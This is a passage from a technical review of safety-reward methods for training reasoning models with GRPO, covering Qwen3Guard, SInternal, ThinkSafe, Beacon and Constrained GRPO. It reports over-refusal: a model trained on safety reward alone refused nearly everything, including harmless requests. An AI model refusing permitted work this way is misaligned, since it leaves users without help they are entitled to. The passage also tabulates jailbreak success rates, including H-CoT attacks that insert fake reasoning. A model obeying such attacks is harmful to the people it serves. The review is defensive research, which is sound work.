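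The two Beaver models used as judges also each have about 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70m, the model they judged. At two bytes per parameter, the judges together need about 28 gigabytes, but the experiment ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The researchers must have compressed the judges or kept part of them outside the card's memory.

The experiment shows that the Beaver models still worked as scoring tools in 2026. It is much less certain that they scored Pythia's responses accurately, because they were trained on the fairly coherent answers of Alpaca-7B and its successors. A 70-million-parameter model often writes muddled or repetitive text, and a cost model could give nonsense a low score because it contains nothing harmful. Human labels for a few hundred of Pythia's responses would be enough to check the scores' accuracy.

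## Safety rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2025 and 2026

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes out its working before it answers, and a program rewards it for getting a maths problem or coding task right. Safety has no set answers to check against, so some developers use a guard model to label each response safe or unsafe, and GRPO uses the label as a reward. This approach has something in common with all three methods of 2023 and 2024, but its users have mostly built it from new software and new reward models.

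### What a guard model rewards

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models, in 2025. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team fine-tuned them on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. The version used for training labels each response safe, controversial or unsafe, and reports whether the response is a refusal. "Controversial" covers cases on which safety policies differ. The team found these cases by training strict and lenient models and marking the examples that the two labelled differently.

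The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, with two different rewards. The first gave a response 1 point if both its reasoning and its final answer were safe, and 0 otherwise. The second, the hybrid reward, also used a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

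All the training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised as jailbreaks. The hybrid reward therefore penalises a refusal even when the request is harmful. The best response to a question about how to become a serial killer says something useful without helping the user become one. For example, it could explain what researchers know about why people kill.

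The penalties are fixed, but their effect changes during training because the algorithm compares responses within a group. Suppose a group contains two detailed answers at −10, a refusal at −5 and a safe, useful response at 1. The average is −6, so the refusal has a small positive advantage of about 0.2 and becomes more likely. Later, a group might contain one refusal and three safe, useful responses. The average is then −0.5, and the refusal's advantage is about −1.7. Training thus encourages refusals while the model is mostly unsafe and discourages them once most responses are safe and useful. Safe RLHF's multiplier also shifts the emphasis from safety to helpfulness as the model improves, but in response to a limit on cost.

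The team used a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. For the test, it took 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set, and it avoided using Qwen3Guard as the judge. These are the results with reasoning switched on:

| Measure | Qwen3-4B | Safety reward only | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 99.7% | 83.4% |
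| Safe, judged by WildGuard | 59.0% | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Refusals | 6.5% | 95.2% | 6.2% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard (general requests) | 13.7% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 65.6% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.9% | 53.1% | 51.2% |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused about half of the harmless ones too, because harmful prompts make up only 90.5% of the total. Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human labels had failed in much the same way.

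The hybrid reward fixed the refusals, but it's less clear how safe the model became. WildGuard, an open guard model, rated 2.6% of its responses unsafe, while the much larger Qwen3-235B rated 16.6% of them unsafe. Judges have more to disagree about when a model tries to reply usefully to a harmful request than when it refuses. The team concludes that the model kept its general capability, although its GPQA score fell by almost five points. The training prompts included no maths or science that might have protected that score.

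### One open setup, step by step

In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on safety and maths together. The models have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they reason well but have had little safety training. The prompts were about 2,000 harmful requests, 1,900 harmless ones and 3,000 maths problems. They ran the training in verl, an open framework for reinforcement learning, on a server with eight NVIDIA H800 processors.

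Each round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws 64 prompts, and the model writes eight responses to each, up to 8,192 tokens long.
2. Qwen3Guard labels the final answers to the safety prompts. For a harmful prompt, a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one 0. For a harmless prompt, the answer must be safe and must not be a refusal to earn 1.
3. For a maths problem, the program accepts a response only if the answer in its final box exactly matches the correct one.
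4. GRPO compares each response with the other seven to the same prompt and updates the model in batches of 16 prompts.

Each prompt has either a safety reward or a maths reward, so the two are never added together. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so doubling every safety reward would have no effect. A developer who wants more emphasis on safety has to add more safety prompts. Because the loss averages over tokens, a long maths solution also counts for more than a short refusal.

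Zhang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, a common term that rewards varied output. They let the probability ratio rise by up to 0.28 but fall by only 0.20 before clipping, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. They also penalised very long responses.

The table compares plain GRPO with GRPO after a first stage that trains the model to judge responses. WildJailbreak and Fortress test the model with disguised harmful requests, while H-CoT inserts fake reasoning to get the model to comply. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that was not used in the GRPO reward, judged the responses to the attacks.

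| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Fortress attacks | H-CoT attacks | Harmless requests answered | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 56.0% | 39.0% | 100% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 80.0% |
| 7B | GRPO | 12.4% | 21.4% | 96% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| 7B | Judging, then GRPO | 3.2% | 11.0% | 64% | 94.3% | 89.8% | 83.3% |
| 8B | None | 48.4% | 51.2% | 100% | 96.0% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
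| 8B | GRPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 94% | 98.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| 8B | Judging, then GRPO | 1.2% | 2.8% | 38% | 98.4% | 84.2% | 60.0% |
| 14B | None | 44.4% | 52.6% | 100% | 95.6% | 88.2% | 86.7% |
| 14B | GRPO | 4.4% | 12.2% | 96% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.0% |
| 14B | Judging, then GRPO | 0.4% | 5.2% | 62% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 80.0% |

Training with plain GRPO and a guard model stopped most of the WildJailbreak attacks that had previously succeeded. The models also answered more harmless requests than before, so rewarding them for not refusing harmless prompts seems to have worked. The training had almost no effect on H-CoT attacks, perhaps because they target the reasoning and the reward depends only on the final answer. Harmful details in the reasoning would also go undetected in both training and testing, unlike in the Qwen team's setup.

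The researchers conclude that the models kept their reasoning ability. That is fair for MATH but doubtful for AIME, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the score counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct. Even so, the number this model solved fell from 25 to 20 after plain GRPO and to 18 after both stages. Training capped responses at half the length allowed in the maths tests and penalised long ones, so the model may have learned to stop too early on the hardest problems.

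### Teaching a model to judge its own answers

The first stage came out of a test in which Zhang and colleagues gave models a list of safety concerns, a prompt and an answer, and asked whether the answer was safe. Safety training hadn't reliably made the models better at this, so a model can evidently learn to refuse without learning to recognise an unsafe answer. The 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 48.4 before training and 54.7 after GRPO, while random guessing scored 62.4.

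Their method, SInternal, trains only this skill. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 criticises them using a list of 11 safety concerns, then judges them safe or unsafe. For harmful prompts, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer. They fine-tune the model on about 6,000 examples to reproduce the criticism and the verdict. Some of the answers it reads are safe responses to harmful requests, but this stage doesn't train it to write them.

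The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model nevertheless fell from 44.4% to 6.8% before any reinforcement learning. The criticism was important to this result, because the attacks succeeded 22.4% of the time against a version trained on verdicts alone. Under attack, the model's reasoning also addressed the safety of its own response in 50% of cases, up from 16%, as judged by GPT-4o.

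The paper compares SInternal with STAR-1, an open dataset based on deliberative alignment, OpenAI's 2024 method for training models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer. STAR-1 contains 1,000 examples of such reasoning from a larger model, and the comparison also included its harmless prompts. Training on STAR-1 lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model to 18.4%, and to 3.6% with GRPO afterwards, but 98% of H-CoT attacks still succeeded. It also made all three models worse at judging answers. The comparison isn't completely even, since STAR-1 had about a third as many training examples as SInternal.

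### Prompts from which GRPO learns nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, call this advantage collapse. If each response has a probability $p$ of being safe, a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

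With eight responses, this is 99% at $p=0.5$, 34% at $p=0.05$ and 8% at $p=0.01$. The formula is symmetrical, so GRPO treats a prompt that the model always answers safely the same as one it never answers safely, although the model needs no further training on the first and needs it most on the second.

In a trial with harmful prompts and a reward of 1 or 0 for each response, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses. If every prompt were equally difficult, that would mean only about 8% of responses were safe. More likely, the model handled some prompts fairly well and failed almost every time on others. The Qwen team had avoided such groups by testing each prompt eight times beforehand and dropping those that gave the same result every time. This saves computation, but the model gets no training on the prompts it always fails.

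Chen and colleagues also observed what they call unsafe diversification. On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high while their meanings became more varied. They explain this with the two terms that remain in the objective when the advantages vanish, a KL penalty with weight $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda_H$. If all the responses within the model's reach are unsafe, the best distribution over them is

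$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

The researchers set both weights to 1, so $\alpha$ is one half. If the original model gives one kind of harmful answer 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, the new shares are 75% and 25%, so the answers are more varied but no safer.

This explanation applies only when training includes an entropy bonus. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, both weights are zero, so neither term spreads the model's answers across different kinds of harm. A developer can therefore avoid this mechanism by changing one setting. Advantage collapse is harder to avoid because it results from how GRPO computes its baseline.

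The settings may also explain why plain GRPO did so much worse in this study. Both groups trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on WildJailbreak with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues reduced successful attacks from 56.0% to 12.4%, but Chen and colleagues only from 53.2% to 36.5%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' GRPO came closer to Zhang and colleagues' result on attacks (12.4%, compared with 6.0%), but the model refused 25.6% of harmless requests. Besides the KL penalty and entropy bonus, Chen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so we can't attribute the gap to any one choice, but it does mean that their GRPO baseline is weak.

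A more finely graded reward would make exact ties rare, but GRPO can then exaggerate small differences between scores. Suppose four unsafe responses have safety scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, as large as if two responses had been perfectly safe and two dangerous. Training then pushes the model firmly towards the slightly less unsafe pair, which may make it safer or may just reinforce noise in the scores.

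### Safe examples from the model itself

If a model never produces a safe response to some prompt, a developer can supply one. The simplest source is a bigger model, but imitating another model's reasoning can make the smaller model's own reasoning worse. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues), which first appeared in January 2026, takes the examples from the model being trained. Before each harmful prompt, the researchers add a sentence saying that the prompt is harmful and telling the model to refuse. The model then reasons its way to a refusal. The researchers use Llama Guard 3 to remove any unsafe responses, then fine-tune the model on the remaining ones, without the added sentence, and on its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

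Their theory starts from a guard model used purely as a filter. Among all distributions that contain only safe responses, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the original with its unsafe responses removed:

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is safe}]}{\alpha(x)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\ln\alpha(x)$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the original model's chance of responding safely. The distance is 0.7 when that chance is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%, so prompts that the original model rarely answers safely require a much bigger change. The optimal model under Safe RLHF's penalty approaches the same distribution as $\lambda$ grows without limit, if the only cost is a fixed amount for each unsafe response. Filtering thus amounts to a strict limit on every response, while Safe RLHF limits only the average cost.

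Filtering alone works badly. The researchers tried leaving out the added sentence that tells the model to refuse, and kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this test only 3% of the time, so the training data consisted mostly of prompts the model could already handle. After training, Qwen3-8B was slightly less safe than before. Adding the instruction to refuse solves this problem but introduces some distortion, because the model may refuse differently from how it would without the instruction.

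Lee and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in that family. The error below is the average of the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on harmless prompts from XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Safety error | Reasoning score | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
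| GRPO with a guard reward | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time, though its reasoning score was 1.7 points lower. Adding the KL term closed most of that gap. Chen and colleagues report mixed results for larger models. ThinkSafe had a far lower safety error than their GRPO baseline on Qwen3-8B (4.5% versus 15.5%), but a higher one on the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (19.1% versus 16.1%). The Qwen3 models were safer to begin with, which fits Lee and colleagues' caveat that the method relies on safety knowledge the model already has. However, GRPO's lower error on the DeepSeek model came with the high rate of over-refusal described above, while ThinkSafe refused only 1.6% of harmless prompts.

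Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged its results, so the scores could be too favourable. The effect seems small. The error for Qwen3-8B was 5.1% when WildGuard did the filtering, and 4.9% when human annotators judged the original version.

Removing the safety reasoning from the refusals and keeping only the final answers raised the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's safety error from 19.1% to 33.7% and lowered its reasoning score by more than three points. On Qwen3-0.6B, the same change slightly improved safety but still lowered the reasoning score.

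### Putting safe examples into GRPO

Beacon, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, combines GRPO with ThinkSafe's data. It makes four changes:

- **Filtering.** The program sorts the eight responses by advantage and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. It trains on the three pairs with the widest gaps and drops the middle one.
- **Safe references.** For each harmful prompt, the model also learns to imitate a safe response from ThinkSafe's data. This still gives it something to learn when all eight of its own responses are unsafe.
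- **Separate rewards.** A reward model scores safety, utility and honesty. Responses to harmful prompts earn their safety score. For harmless prompts, the reward is either the safety score or the average of all three, whichever is lower.
- **KL penalty on harmless prompts.** An extra penalty keeps the model's answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones.

The third change discourages over-refusal. If a refusal of a harmless question scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, its reward is the average, 0.6. A useful answer that scores 0.8 for safety, 0.9 for utility and 0.8 for honesty earns its safety score, 0.8. The useful answer therefore gets the higher reward, whereas the refusal would have got it if only safety counted.

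| Training of Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak, harmful responses | XSTest, harmless requests refused | Safety error | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% | 76.1% |
| DPO | 34.9% | 2.0% | 17.9% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 30.1% | 2.0% | 15.5% | 78.1% |
| NGRPO, a general fix for advantage collapse | 32.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 23.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 78.7% |
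| ThinkSafe | 7.4% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 78.4% |
| Beacon | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 80.6% |

Beacon had the lowest safety error on all four main models tested, and GPT-6 and human judges gave it similar scores. Four kinds of automated attack also succeeded least often against Beacon, at 1.3% on average, compared with 6.6% against ThinkSafe and about 12% against GRPO.

In the table, the safe references seem to matter more than the repair of GRPO. NGRPO and two other general fixes for advantage collapse did no better than plain GRPO, while ThinkSafe, which uses no reinforcement learning, removed most of the error. A fairer test of Beacon would start GRPO from a model already trained on ThinkSafe's data. The row for fine-tuning followed by GRPO looks like that test, but its error is almost three times ThinkSafe's. Either the fine-tuning used weaker data than ThinkSafe's, or GRPO undid much of the benefit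 of fine-tuning.

Tests of Beacon's individual parts don't settle the question because their figures are inconsistent. For the version with only the filter and the safe references, the table lists a safety error of 2.4% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%. If the safety error is again an average of four rates, over-refusal alone would contribute 3.6 points, more than the reported total. Either that row uses a different average or one of the numbers is wrong. In the same table, only about half of the fully trained model's responses to harmful prompts were safe, although no more than 4% were harmful on any of the three benchmarks. The training prompts may be much harder than the benchmarks, or the figure of one half may come from a stricter scorer or an earlier point in training.

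The evidence for the separate rewards and the KL penalty is easier to interpret. Adding both to the filter and safe references lowered over-refusal from 14.4% to 1.2%. Adding only one lowered it to between 7% and 8%.

### Guard labels and learned costs

A guard model does much the same job as Safe RLHF's cost model but provides less information. With a reward of 1 or 0, a mild insult and working instructions for a bomb get the same score, whereas a learned cost model can score them differently. This matters more with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO compares rewards within a group of responses, and a group of unsafe responses could differ in learned cost but would all get the same binary reward.

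Guard models' verdicts evidently differ from some of the human labels behind Safe RLHF, so a developer who replaces a Beaver cost model with a guard model may also change what counts as harmful. The Qwen team tested its guard models on responses from two PKU-Alignment datasets. The 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 86.6 on BeaverTails but 70.5 on the Safe RLHF data. Llama Guard 3 scored 67.9 and 45.2 on the same two sets.

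None of these four setups has a limit on average cost or a multiplier that responds to it, so they lack the defining part of Safe RLHF even where they still use its data. They balance safety and helpfulness through fixed penalties, the mixture of prompts or the choice of examples.

### Fixed penalties and fitted weights

The Qwen team's hybrid reward is structured much like OpenAI's rule-based rewards. It starts with a helpfulness score and adjusts it according to two yes-or-no judgements: whether the response is unsafe and whether it refuses. OpenAI's method uses about 14 judgements per response and can distinguish a polite refusal from a judgemental one. The Qwen team's guard model produces both labels in one pass per response, which is an advantage when GRPO samples eight responses to every prompt.

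The bigger difference is that Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to ranked examples, while the Qwen team used round figures of −10 and −5. One advantage of a cap over a weighted sum is that no amount of helpfulness can lift an unsafe response above −10. But the cap depends just as much on the scale of the helpfulness score. If a new reward model gave scores ten times as large, a safe but clumsy answer could go from −1.5 to −15 and rank below a dangerous one at −10. Unlike fitting to ranked examples, using a fixed cap would not catch this error.

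Beacon's reward is the equally weighted average of three scores from a short rubric. It does not use separate statements about the response. Chen and colleagues also cite QA-LIGN, a 2025 method that breaks a constitution into questions and answers, so it is probably closer to OpenAI's rules.

### Written principles without revision

SInternal preserves the most of constitutional AI. It keeps the defining part, in which a language model, here Claude, uses written principles to criticise and label the trained model's own answers, and the labels become training data. It keeps only part of the self-critique, because the smaller model learns to copy Claude's critiques. The smaller model doesn't revise its answers, and the labels are used to teach it to judge responses, not to rank responses for a reward model.

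The exact wording of the principles made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 11 concerns with the 14 detailed categories of Llama Guard 4, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded just as often, and Fortress attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time, up from 19.2%.

ThinkSafe's training data resembles the revisions in constitutional AI's first stage, since both teach a model to give safe responses without the instructions that first produced them. But ThinkSafe only instructs the model to refuse, without giving it principles or asking it to critique its response.

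| Work | Where safety enters training | Closest older part | What it lacks | Link to the older work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Reward | Scored rules | Fitted weights | Tests its guard models on PKU-Alignment's data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning data, then reward | Constitution | Revision, and critiques by the model itself as training data | Cite constitutional AI only |
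| Lee and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | Constitutional revisions | Written principles and critique | Cite none of the three methods |
| Chen and colleagues | Reward and imitation of safe references | Scored rules | Fitted weights | Cite none of the three methods |

None of these four methods trains the language model directly on preference pairs, the starting point for most of the earlier work. The Qwen team's hybrid reward still uses the pairs indirectly, because its helpfulness score comes from a model trained on them. Zhang and colleagues, who built on verl and a general fine-tuning library, have published their code, as have Lee and colleagues. Someone who wants to train a reasoning model for safety can therefore start from public software without installing anything from the 2023 and 2024 releases.

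## Lagrangian constraints in GRPO: the 2026 port and what can go wrong in it

The reasoning setups of 2025 and 2026 balance safety and helpfulness without a limit on average cost or a multiplier. In February 2026, Girgis and colleagues added both to GRPO and called the result Constrained GRPO. The obvious implementation, which subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and runs GRPO on the difference, can lose much of the multiplier's effect because GRPO rescales that difference within each group of responses. Most of the paper is about where in the calculation to apply the multiplier.

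### A limit on how often the model breaks a rule

Constrained GRPO uses indicator costs, which are 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is therefore the violation rate, and a limit of 0.05 means that at most 5% of responses may break the rule. That limit is much easier to interpret than Safe RLHF's limit of −3. Indicator costs also remove one source of the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues criticised, because safe responses can't have negative costs that offset a very harmful one. But the rate is still an average over prompts, and an indicator, like a guard model's label, doesn't measure how harmful a response is.

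Each constraint $k$ has a trainable number $z_k$, and the reward has its own, $z_R$. A softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R}+\sum_{j}e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_R=1-\sum_k\lambda_k$$

While the violation rate for constraint $k$ is over its limit, $\lambda_k$ rises, which lowers the weights on the reward and the other constraints. With only one constraint, the weights match those Safe RLHF gets by dividing by $1+\lambda$. If $\nu=e^{z_1-z_R}$, the reward has weight $1/(1+\nu)$ and the cost has weight $\nu/(1+\nu)$, so $\nu$ corresponds to Safe RLHF's $\lambda$.

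The shared total has a drawback when there are several constraints. Girgis and colleagues warn that if the model can't meet one of them, progress on others could stop completely. The impossible constraint would keep taking weight from the rest.

### Combining before or after normalisation

A developer can combine the reward and costs into one score and then normalise it:

$$S_i=\lambda_R R_i-\sum_k\lambda_k C_{k,i},\qquad A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

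Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each cost separately, then combine the results:

$$A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}$$

Suppose a group of responses to the serial-killer question contains two detailed answers and two refusals, and the reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage, combining first | Advantage, normalising first |
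|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very detailed answer | 4 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| Less detailed answer | 2 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.09 |

Combining before normalising strongly reinforces the most detailed dangerous answer and discourages both refusals. Normalising first reinforces that answer only slightly and also makes both refusals slightly more likely.

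Girgis and colleagues explain the difference by calculating the weight that each normalised component really receives when a developer combines first:

$$\tilde\lambda_j=\lambda_j\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

The standard deviations here are 1.22 for the reward, 0.50 for the cost and 0.43 for the combined score. The effective weights are therefore 1.41 for the reward and 0.58 for the cost, although the developer set equal weights.

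With equal weights, the Lagrangian counts one violation as one point of reward, so the combined score is right to rank a detailed answer scoring $4-1$ above a refusal scoring $1-0$. Normalising first changes the penalty for a violation to $1.22/0.50$, or about 2.45 points of reward, and this penalty varies between groups. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, but argue that it makes training more stable.

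The case for normalising reward and cost separately before combining them is stronger when every response in a group has the same reward. Suppose all four responses have a reward of 2, two of them break the rule, and the cost has a weight of 0.01. The combined scores differ by only 0.01, but GRPO scales them to advantages of −1 for the violations and +1 for the others, as if only the cost mattered. Normalising first gives −0.01 and +0.01, which reflects the small weight.

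### What the theorem adds

The paper's main theorem describes how the update from one group changes when a multiplier changes. Let $g$ be the gradient for the group if the developer combines first, ignoring clipping. $N_k$ is the part that comes from cost $k$, and $D$ is the weighted sum of all the parts before the division by $\sigma_S$. Leaving the softmax aside,

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_k}=-\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S}+\frac{D}{\sigma_S^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,C_k)$$

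The term with $N_k$ is the intended effect, a harder push away from violations. The term with $D$ is a side effect that arises because raising the multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, which divides the reward and every cost. Girgis and colleagues conclude that adjusting one multiplier disturbs the relative contributions of all the other components. Normalising the reward and each cost before combining them removes this side effect, so raising one multiplier affects the other components only through the softmax, which lowers their weights.

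In the formula, the side effect is a multiple of $D$, the direction the group was already pushing the model, so within a single group it changes the size of the step but not the balance between reward and cost. The balance shifts only when training adds up many groups, because each group has its own $\sigma_S$.

### Groups in which every response is unsafe

Neither order of operations helps if all four responses to the serial-killer question are dangerous. Every cost then equals the group average of 1, so each normalised cost is zero and the multiplier has no effect.

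But the reward still varies. If the rewards are again 4, 2, 1 and 1, normalising before combining with equal weights gives advantages of 0.82, 0, −0.41 and −0.41. Raising the cost's weight to 0.9 shrinks them to 0.16, 0, −0.08 and −0.08 but doesn't reverse them. Combining before normalising is worse, because the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 for any cost weight below 1. Either way, the helpfulness reward trains the model to give the most helpful dangerous answer. If a guard model's label were the only reward, the model would learn nothing from this group, which is the advantage collapse that Chen and colleagues measured.

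The unsafe responses also count towards the violation rate. If the limit is 5% and the model always fails on 10% of prompts, it can't meet the limit even if it answers all the others safely. The multiplier will keep rising, and the extra pressure will fall on prompts where the model already gives some safe responses. That could lead to over-refusal without any improvement on the prompts the model always fails.

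PPO's cost critic behaves differently in this case, which neither Girgis and colleagues nor the other papers on constrained GRPO discuss. The critic learns from all the prompts together. If it predicts a cost of 0.6 for the serial-killer question and all four responses cost 1, each response has a cost advantage of 0.4, and a larger multiplier discourages all four more strongly. This benefit may not last, because if the model keeps failing on such prompts, an accurate critic will learn to predict a cost close to 1, and the cost advantage will shrink towards zero in PPO too. The critic also can't provide an example of a safe answer for the model to learn from.

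*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes a critic-free method that avoids the cancellation by subtracting a penalty for violations *after* normalising, so every trajectory in a batch can have a negative advantage. The task was to manage the engine and battery of a hybrid vehicle over 3,605 steps and finish with the battery near a target charge. The method kept to the target in 75.4% of cases on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and it needed both the added penalty and its own multipliers to do so. The paper's theorem about favouring successful trajectories still assumes that each batch contains at least one. In a language model, the same change would make all the sampled dangerous answers less likely, but it would not determine what replaces them. ThinkSafe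 addresses that by supplying safe examples.

### Gridworld, driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues first tested Constrained GRPO on an agent crossing a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and the agent had to stop and recharge before its battery ran low. The limits for lava and low battery were 1% each.

Combining first drove both violation rates almost to zero early on. Normalising first let them rise towards the limits, which left the agent freer to reach the goal, and produced results that varied less across five runs. In a separate test with fixed weights, combining first nearly eliminated steps onto lava even when the lava weight was only 0.01, much as in the example with equal rewards. Combining first therefore gives more influence to whichever component varies most within the group, so it doesn't always favour reward over safety.

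The driving experiment used Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that reads images and text, on the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The model had to avoid causing collisions, stay on drivable ground and keep to the correct direction of travel, each 99% of the time. The objective was progress and comfort. In the table, "GRPO on overall score" means the reward was the benchmark's own score, which drops to zero after a serious violation.

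| Method | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision, real scenes | On drivable ground, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| GRPO on overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% |
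| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% |

Constrained GRPO had the best overall score on real scenes and clearly outperformed the combining-first method. But it missed all three of its 99% targets in testing, coming closest on driving direction (98.9% on real scenes). PPO had fewer collisions than Constrained GRPO and did better on the synthetic scenes. However, it drove more cautiously, making less progress along the route, and needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as its critic.

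The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The objective was to keep answers short, with constraints on correctness, format and whether the final answer was a whole number. Girgis and colleagues set lower correctness targets for smaller models because an impossible target could have stalled training.

| Model size | Target for correctness | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Combining first | Normalising first |
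|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

All the models met their targets on the training problems, according to the paper, but none met the correctness target on the test problems. A limit enforced during training may therefore not hold on new prompts, and a developer who wants at most 5% harmful responses in use may need a stricter limit in training.

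None of these three experiments tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Simple programs compute the costs, rather than a model trained on human judgements, so the paper ports Safe RLHF's limit and multiplier but not its learned cost.

### GDPO and framework support

GDPO, the other method in the GSM8K comparison, also normalises each reward separately, but it has no limits or multipliers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) came out a month before Constrained GRPO. The method adds up the normalised rewards with fixed weights, then normalises again across the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

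The argument for GDPO is that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two responses, one of which earns neither reward. Ordinary GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better one earns one reward or both. When it earns both, GDPO doubles these advantages, before the batch normalisation.

Another of the paper's examples doesn't work as described. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO learns nothing. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO's advantages are also zero, although the paper says they would not be. If the rewards were safety and helpfulness, this would be a group of two refusals and one dangerous answer, and only unequal weights could give GDPO anything to learn from.

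The experiments nevertheless favour GDPO. On a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of responses in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted responses. In a maths test with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, GDPO scored 29.4% on AIME problems and GRPO 23.1%, although the model had scored 29.8% before training, when no limit applied.

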